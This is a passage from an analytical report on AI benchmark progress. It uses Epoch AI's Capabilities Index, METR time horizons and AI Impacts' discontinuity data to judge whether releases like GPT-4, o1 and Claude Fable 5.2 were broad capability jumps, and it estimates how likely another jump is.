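The index allows the subtraction for overall capability, but not for individual benchmarks. The table lists every date from GPT-4's release to June 2026 on which a model set a new record in Epoch AI's data. When two models set records on the same day, it gives only the higher score. The last column subtracts the improvement expected since the previous record, using Epoch AI's rates of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models up to September 2024 and 14 points a year for reasoning models afterwards.

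| Date | Model | Index score | Step | Step beyond trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | n/a | n/a |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 | −5.5 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
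| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 | −2.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
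| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 | −1.0 |

The two largest of the 17 steps are those of o1-mini and o1. Together they make up 12.7 of the 23.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The largest of the other 15 steps is 3.2 points, about half their average. o1-mini and o1 are also the only models in the list whose 90% intervals lie entirely above the previous record-holder's range.

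September's step stands out more clearly than December's once the trend is subtracted. December's step exceeds the trend by about 4.5 points at the old rate, but by only 2.3 at the faster rate, which is not much more than o3's 1.8. Which rate to use depends on whether o1 is treated as a second jump or as the first few months of faster progress. The series ends before GPT-6 Astra, so it cannot show whether any release since June 2026 was comparable.

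The series begins with GPT-4, so it does not include GPT-4's own step. GPT-4 scores 13 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that its step was about twice as large as either o1 step. The estimate is rough, since the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 4 points lower than the March version, possibly because the two were tested on different benchmarks.

GPT-4 then kept the record for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median lead since then at about seven weeks. A long lead can reflect a large jump, but it also depends on how quickly competitors release models, and GPT-4 had far fewer serious competitors than a model does now. The −5.5 in the table reflects how little the record moved for almost a year after GPT-4,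 so a jump followed by a pause could still fit a steady long-run trend.

The index is of little use for GPT-3 because Ho and colleagues had only a handful of models from before 2023, and their entry for GPT-3 is text-davinci-001, a later version of the model. They estimate the gain from text-davinci-001 to GPT-4 at 0.6 capability units and the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1. Many people were more impressed by the first gain. One reason may be that the second came in smaller steps, with nine other models setting records between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

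### Did mathematics tests produce the o1 steps?

A step on the index can come from a moderate gain on most benchmarks or a large gain on a few. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The four benchmarks that consist purely of mathematics problems (GSM8K, MATH, FrontierMath and a practice version of AIME) have more influence than their number suggests, because three of them are among the five that Epoch AI runs itself, on many of the same models.

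The September record is a sign of this tilt. o1-mini, a small model, scored slightly higher on the index than o1-preview and almost 10 points higher than GPT-4o mini, but it did worse than GPT-4o mini on both of OpenAI's tests of factual knowledge. o1-mini would have scored lower on an index that gave more weight to factual knowledge.

DeepSeek's models are the clearest case because V3 and R1 share a pretrained base. R1 scores 6.6 points higher than V3 on the index, a gap as large as the September step. R1 improved far more on contest mathematics and programming than on factual recall, so the index can rise this much even when gains are quite concentrated.

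Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general one. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on the mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160. If mathematics alone had produced the steps, the o1 models' scores would have risen far more on the mathematics index than on the software index. This comparison would be noisy for any one model, because a domain score can come from as few as two benchmarks.

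Ho and colleagues ran a broader check to find out whether developers had inflated their results by optimising for particular tests. They divided benchmarks from 2024 onwards into nine that a major developer had reported and ten that none had. Both mathematics benchmarks in the comparison were in the first group. The second included games, computer-aided design, fiction writing and visual physics. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This average over many models doesn't rule out a larger difference for o1, but it makes it unlikely that the index as a whole measures little besides mathematics.

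METR's time horizon uses mainly software tasks and no contest mathematics. Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024, compared with 90% for the index. Mathematics therefore can't fully explain the faster progress in that period. The comparison doesn't rule out coding as the explanation, and programs can check most software tasks as easily as sums.

### The April 2024 breakpoint

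Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate of progress. They fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of record-setting models and estimated the date at which the lines meet as part of the fit. That date was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. On the scale of the published index, these rates are roughly 8 and 16 points a year.

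That is before any reasoning model came out, but a fit whose lines have to meet tends to date the change too early when the scores really contain a step. A series that begins in 2023 also leaves out the jump to GPT-4 but includes the slow year after it, which makes later progress look faster by comparison. The record rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. When Ho and colleagues added the few earlier models they had, the acceleration shrank to about 1.7 times and its date moved to the middle of 2024. Epoch AI has since extended the index back to December 2021 and still finds that progress almost doubled in speed, but it advises caution with scores from before 2023.

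When Ho and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which progress never accelerated, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If a real acceleration has a prior probability of 50% and the method never misses one, a detection raises that probability only to 72%. In the historical data, the rate of progress increased by a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling the researchers required to count as a detection.

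They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. In this case, other evidence also suggests an acceleration, including the faster growth in METR's time horizon and the two large steps by the o1 models. But Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line extension of the existing trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have only slightly underestimated the best models of the following year.

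## What the record implies about the chance of another broad jump

The first reasoning models gained far more in contest mathematics than on general tests. Whether that counts as a broad jump depends on the definition. A useful definition is a single release in which scores on most evaluations in several domains rise clearly more than the trend predicts. This excludes releases that raise every score by the expected amount and releases that are far ahead of the trend in only one domain.

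### Which of the landmarks qualify

Nobody can apply this definition exactly to the three landmarks, because it requires a trend for each benchmark and most had too few earlier scores to provide one. The rougher evidence available is enough to apply two approximate versions, one loose and one strict. The loose version requires that most scores in several domains rose by more than 3 points and that at least one overall measure puts the release ahead of its trend. The strict version also requires the typical gain outside mathematics and coding to be ahead of the trend.

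| Release | Scores that rose | Overall measure | Outside mathematics and coding | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 48 of 51 tests | About six months early for its size | Smooth rise with model size | Yes | Doubtful |
| GPT-4 | All seven academic benchmarks | 13 index points above GPT-3.5 Turbo | Large gains in law, science and common sense | Yes | Probably |
| First reasoning models | All nine scores in DeepSeek's comparison | About 5 index points above the trend | Smaller gains than a common shock would predict | Yes | No |

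GPT-4 comes closest to meeting the strict version, but whether it does depends on where the trend starts. Its gains over GPT-3.5, which was less than four months older, were much too large for ordinary progress, but when compared with GPT-3, which was almost three years older, it was on trend by METR's time horizon. GPT-3 is doubtful because its average on ordinary language tests showed no unusual change at the largest size, although someone who considers few-shot learning itself the advance could reasonably include it. That makes one or two jumps under the strict version and three under the loose one.

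### The base rate per year

If broad jumps happen at random and at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one within a year is

1 − e^(−k/T)

where k is the number of events and T is the number of years in which they occurred. From May 2020 to December 2026 is about 6.5 years.

| Events counted | Chance of another within a year | Exact 95% Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.4% to 58% |
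| 2 | 26% | 4% to 67% |
| 3 | 37% | 9% to 74% |

The intervals are wide because a handful of events is compatible with very different rates. With two events, the expected number over the whole period could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2. Whether GPT-3 counts as a broad jump changes the estimate by 12 percentage points, but the interval for two events spans 63 points, so classifying the old cases better would help only a little.

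The formula also assumes that the rate of broad jumps has stayed the same since 2020. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and o1-preview came 18 months after GPT-4. By December 2026, another 27 months had passed without a release that everyone would count as a broad jump. Three intervals are too few to show whether jumps are becoming more or less common.

### Why the count is probably too high

The period starts in May 2020 because that is when OpenAI described GPT-3, so it was bound to contain at least one event. Leaving GPT-3 out of the count but keeping the years after it removes this bias. The estimate then falls from 26% to 14% if the two events were GPT-3 and GPT-4, and from 37% to 26% if all three landmarks qualify. Another solution is to start the period earlier, in June 2018. Two events would then give 21% a year, but someone would also have to check the models of 2018 and 2019.

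The three landmarks are in the sample because people remember them as leaps. Choosing cases by reputation tends to make jumps look more common than checking every release in order would. It could also miss broad improvements that attracted little attention. A large omission is unlikely in the period that the Epoch Capabilities Index covers well, because apart from the o1 models, no record-setting model between February 2024 and June 2026 beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points.

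Long gaps between releases also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Developers now release models much more often, so the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is a poor guide to the gain from a single future release.

### GPT-3 to GPT-4 and GPT-4 to GPT-5

Epoch AI compared the two generational gains after GPT-5 came out in August 2025. It found dramatic benchmark improvements in both, but its method made this likely because it looked for benchmarks that were widely cited at the time and that the earlier model had struggled with, which left plenty of room for improvement. Epoch measured the gains in percentage points and acknowledged that the comparison was subjective. It used later versions of GPT-4 on some tests, which probably understates the gain to GPT-5.

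METR's time horizon is more informative because it puts all three generations on one scale. The 36-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 5.2 doublings in 34 months, or one every six and a half months. The 25-fold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 4.6 doublings in 29 months, or one every six months. Epoch AI judged both increases consistent with the long-run trend.

Measured by time horizon, GPT-4 was no more of a jump than GPT-5. But the time horizon comes mainly from software tasks, so it can't show whether GPT-4's gains on law or biology exams were also on trend. A comparison that starts in 2020 also averages the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, where the argument for a jump is strongest, over a longer period.

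### The base rate per frontier release

We can also count releases instead of years. Epoch AI's data contain 18 dates from March 2023 to June 2026 on which a model set a record on the index, counting GPT-4's release as the first. If GPT-4 and the first reasoning models were both broad jumps, the rate is two in 18, or 11% per record-setting release, with an exact 95% interval from 1% to 35%.

This series also starts with a broad jump, GPT-4. Without it, the rate is one in 17 (6%) under the loose version and zero in 17 under the strict one. Zero in 17 doesn't rule out a rate well above zero. If each release had a 16% chance of being a broad jump, a run of 17 without one would still happen about 5% of the time.

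Since GPT-4 lost its lead, the median model has stayed at the top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder, which implies roughly seven new leaders a year. If each release has a 6% chance of bringing a broad jump, the chance of at least one within a year would be 35%. An estimate based on elapsed time, using the same single jump between March 2023 and June 2026, gives 26%. The first estimate is higher because the lead changes more often now than it did in the year GPT-4 led.

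Elapsed time is probably a better guide to the chance of another broad jump than the number of releases. More frequent releases would bring more jumps only if each release were a separate chance at one. The most likely causes of the past jumps were a much larger pretraining run and a new kind of training, and releasing intermediate versions doesn't make either happen more often.

### GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

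GPT-5, which came out after the three famous cases, scored 2.5 points above the previous record on the index, almost exactly what the trend predicted. It was far better than GPT-4 in many domains, but other models had already made most of that improvement.

Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had the best score on nineteen benchmarks. Its step on the index, however, was 2.8 points, only 1.2 more than expected. A model can come first on a test by a single point, so a company can lead on almost every benchmark without a broad jump, especially when the previous leaders are several months old.

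Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is harder to classify. AI Stats, a website that collects published scores, lists it at 64.7% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions in many academic subjects. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 58.7% a month earlier, so the logit gain was about 0.25. A gain across so many subjects is better evidence of breadth than a gain in mathematics alone, but it is still only one score. Mythos Preview isn't among the record-setters in Epoch AI's data, so we can't compare an overall step with the trend.

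GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, had the most striking single result, but it was not a broad jump. It scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, with the same harness. Its gains elsewhere were moderate, and it trailed rivals on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. It led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 9 points on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, but by only 2 points on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

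### Claude Fable 5.2, a possible fourth case

The strongest recent candidate for another broad jump came in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning, vision, science and robotics. The two names refer to the same underlying model with different safeguards. Hindustan Times gives scores on four benchmarks for this model and for GPT-6 Astra, a model about two months older.

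| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra | Fable or Mythos 5.2 | Logit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | Programming | 65.5% | 69.9% | 0.20 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research with tools | 68.1% | 74.6% | 0.32 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 41.4% | 51.4% | 0.40 |
| RoboDojo | Controlling a simulated robot | 29.8% | 64.9% | 1.47 |

All four scores rose by more than 3 points. Treating each percentage as a share of tasks solved gives a median logit gain of 0.36 and a participation ratio of 0.58. GPT-4's median gain over GPT-3.5 was 1.00, and its ratio was 0.83. The new gains seem smaller and less even, though four tests are a poor sample and the two sets share no tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still scored higher on AutomationBench, at 53.9%.

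Fable 5.2 has an overall score of 174 on Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's index. Claude Fable 5 had set the record at 162.5 in June. The rise of 11.5 points in five months is about twice what would be expected from a trend of 14 points a year, and the excess is roughly as large as the September 2024 step. But Astra came out in between, so the rise was not all due to one release. The two scores may also be on slightly different scales, since GPT-4 is at 122 on Globaia's chart but at 126.2 in the edition of the index that has Fable 5 at 162.5.

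Reports from users give less reason to call Fable 5.2 a broad jump. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi considers it a major advance on long and difficult tasks but not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Anthropic also recommends Opus 5.5 for most work. However, thezvi is only one writer, and easy tasks can't show much difference between strong models.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model can improve a great deal and still fall short of that standard, so the result is better evidence of how capable these models are than of how much the latest ones improved.

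Biology provides some evidence from outside coding. Anthropic asked graders how long teams of experts would have needed to reproduce their work without the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes an estimate of 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but calls the biology results overall a modest improvement.

Fable 5.2 could qualify under the loose version, but there is too little evidence to count it under the strict one. Including it would raise the loose count to four and the annual estimate from 37% to 46%, or from 26% to 37% without GPT-3. One recent, disputed case can change the estimate by about 10 points, which is another sign that the count is too small to support a precise estimate.

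### The largest steps in years of earlier progress

Points on an index have no natural meaning, so it helps to convert a step into time. The research group AI Impacts explains how it did this for technologies in general in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It divided the gain since the last record by the past rate of progress, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. For example, if a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

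The same calculation works for the index. Epoch AI estimates earlier progress at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and about 8 for all leading models before April 2024.

| Step | Points | Years ahead, at 6 a year | Years ahead, at 8 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 | 13.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini | 6.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| o1-mini to o1 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

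The last row uses the old rates because AI Impacts generally waited for a third point before recognising a new, faster trend. Treating the two o1 steps as one event gives 1.6 years at 6 points a year. GPT-4's row is the least certain because both rates come almost entirely from models released after it. If GPT-3.5 Turbo's true score were at the bottom of its 90% interval, GPT-4 would have been just over three years ahead.

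None of the steps comes near the ten years of progress that would make it a substantial discontinuity, but almost nothing on this index could. The whole rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2 on Globaia's chart is 52 points, or less than nine years of progress at 6 points a year, so it would have fallen short even if it had all happened in one day. The threshold suits bridges and ships, whose records moved slowly for centuries. But by the rough conversion that Epoch AI gave when the index launched, one year of AI progress at the old rate was worth more than a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a jump of two years could matter a great deal.

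### Discontinuities in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020) examined 38 trends in areas such as bridge spans, explosives and flight. Twenty of them had at least one discontinuity, meaning a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The researchers judged 20 of the 88 discontinuities to be clear departures from a well-established trend. Fourteen of those 20 were jumps of at least a hundred years, and these 14 made up 1.4% of new data points.

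Even that rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI trends they examined had a jump of ten years or more. One was the error rate in an image-recognition contest, including the 2012 entry AlexNet, and the other was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate extremely low and reports no convincing reason to expect a higher one for AI, though it treats the question as open.

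Historical discontinuities can also be narrow. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in their cost-effectiveness. It counts an event even if it broke the trend in only one interesting measure, as Astra may have done on ARC-AGI-3. A broad jump requires several measures to move together, so it should be rarer.

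Some jumps also marked the start of faster progress. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year before a jump in 1987, and by 5.7 afterwards. The airspeed record also rose faster after a jump in 1956. The first reasoning models seem to have started faster progress on the index too, though with a smaller jump. Faster progress makes a second jump harder, because the next release has to exceed a steeper trend.

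### Google DeepMind's argument that general capabilities rarely jump

Shah and colleagues argue that large jumps in general capabilities are unlikely as long as computation, data and research effort grow gradually. One of their reasons is that progress in a field with thousands of researchers depends on solving many smaller problems. If a capability requires solutions to all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can replace one another, overall progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, so good and bad luck tend to average out.

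They also cite studies that predicted the results of larger models from smaller ones. One predicted scores on broad benchmarks, including MMLU, after a tenfold increase in computation, with errors of up to 20 points. That is too imprecise to exclude a broad jump, since GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 on MMLU was 16 points. Another study predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within 1 point, using a twentieth of the computation. That is much stronger evidence, but it covers only larger runs of the same kind of training.

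Shah and colleagues found that most jumps on individual tasks are smaller than 50 points. They found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90%, including GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect. In both cases, computation had increased about tenfold or more.

A newer explanation for such jumps is random variation in training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of copies of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Copies that differed only in their random starting point tended to either succeed or mostly fail. As network size increased, the share of successful copies rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly.

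If large models behave in the same way, a jump on one test may be partly due to a lucky training run. Luck would rarely raise scores on forty benchmarks at once if it affected each skill independently, but it could if many of the tests relied on the same skill. Zhao and colleagues took 80 copies of a small language model, randomly reset the final layers of each, and retrained them on text that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near 0% on MMLU because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. Learning the format could raise scores on every multiple-choice benchmark without making the model much more knowledgeable.

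### How new methods or spending could break the trend

Shah and colleagues think a radically different training method could follow its own curve and start well above the current one, though they consider this unlikely. Reasoning training is the obvious test. It raised o1's GPQA Diamond score far more than spending the same small amount of computation on extra pretraining would have, so o1 was a clear break relative to computation. The jump fits their view better if research effort also counts as an input, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much effort the method took. Because o1's gains were uneven, it is also only a partial counterexample to a claim about general capabilities.

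A sudden increase in spending could also break the trend over time, even if capabilities follow computation exactly. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that training computation has grown about fourfold a year. A company that suddenly used ten times as much computation as anyone before it would be about 20 months ahead of that trend. GPT-3 was roughly a tenfold step in model size. Another tenfold step would be much harder to pay for, because the cost of training leading models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024, according to the same paper. Larger pretraining runs also raised scores most evenly in the past, so another one may be the more likely route to a jump that is broad in the strict sense.

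AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress in every area at once. thezvi reports METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Shah and colleagues expect such feedback to increase research effort, so capabilities could rise very quickly over time while still following the inputs. On a chart of capabilities against time, this would look like a steeper slope if companies released models every few weeks, or like a broad jump if a company kept its models to itself for a year and then released one.

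Finally, capabilities can rise without a new release, and a base rate calculated from releases would miss such a jump. Shah and colleagues warn that people outside a company could discover a better way to use a model that is already on sale, which would give all its users new abilities before anyone had tested them for safety. As a small example, OpenAI found that two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, although this discovery came from the company itself and it reported the effect on only one benchmark.
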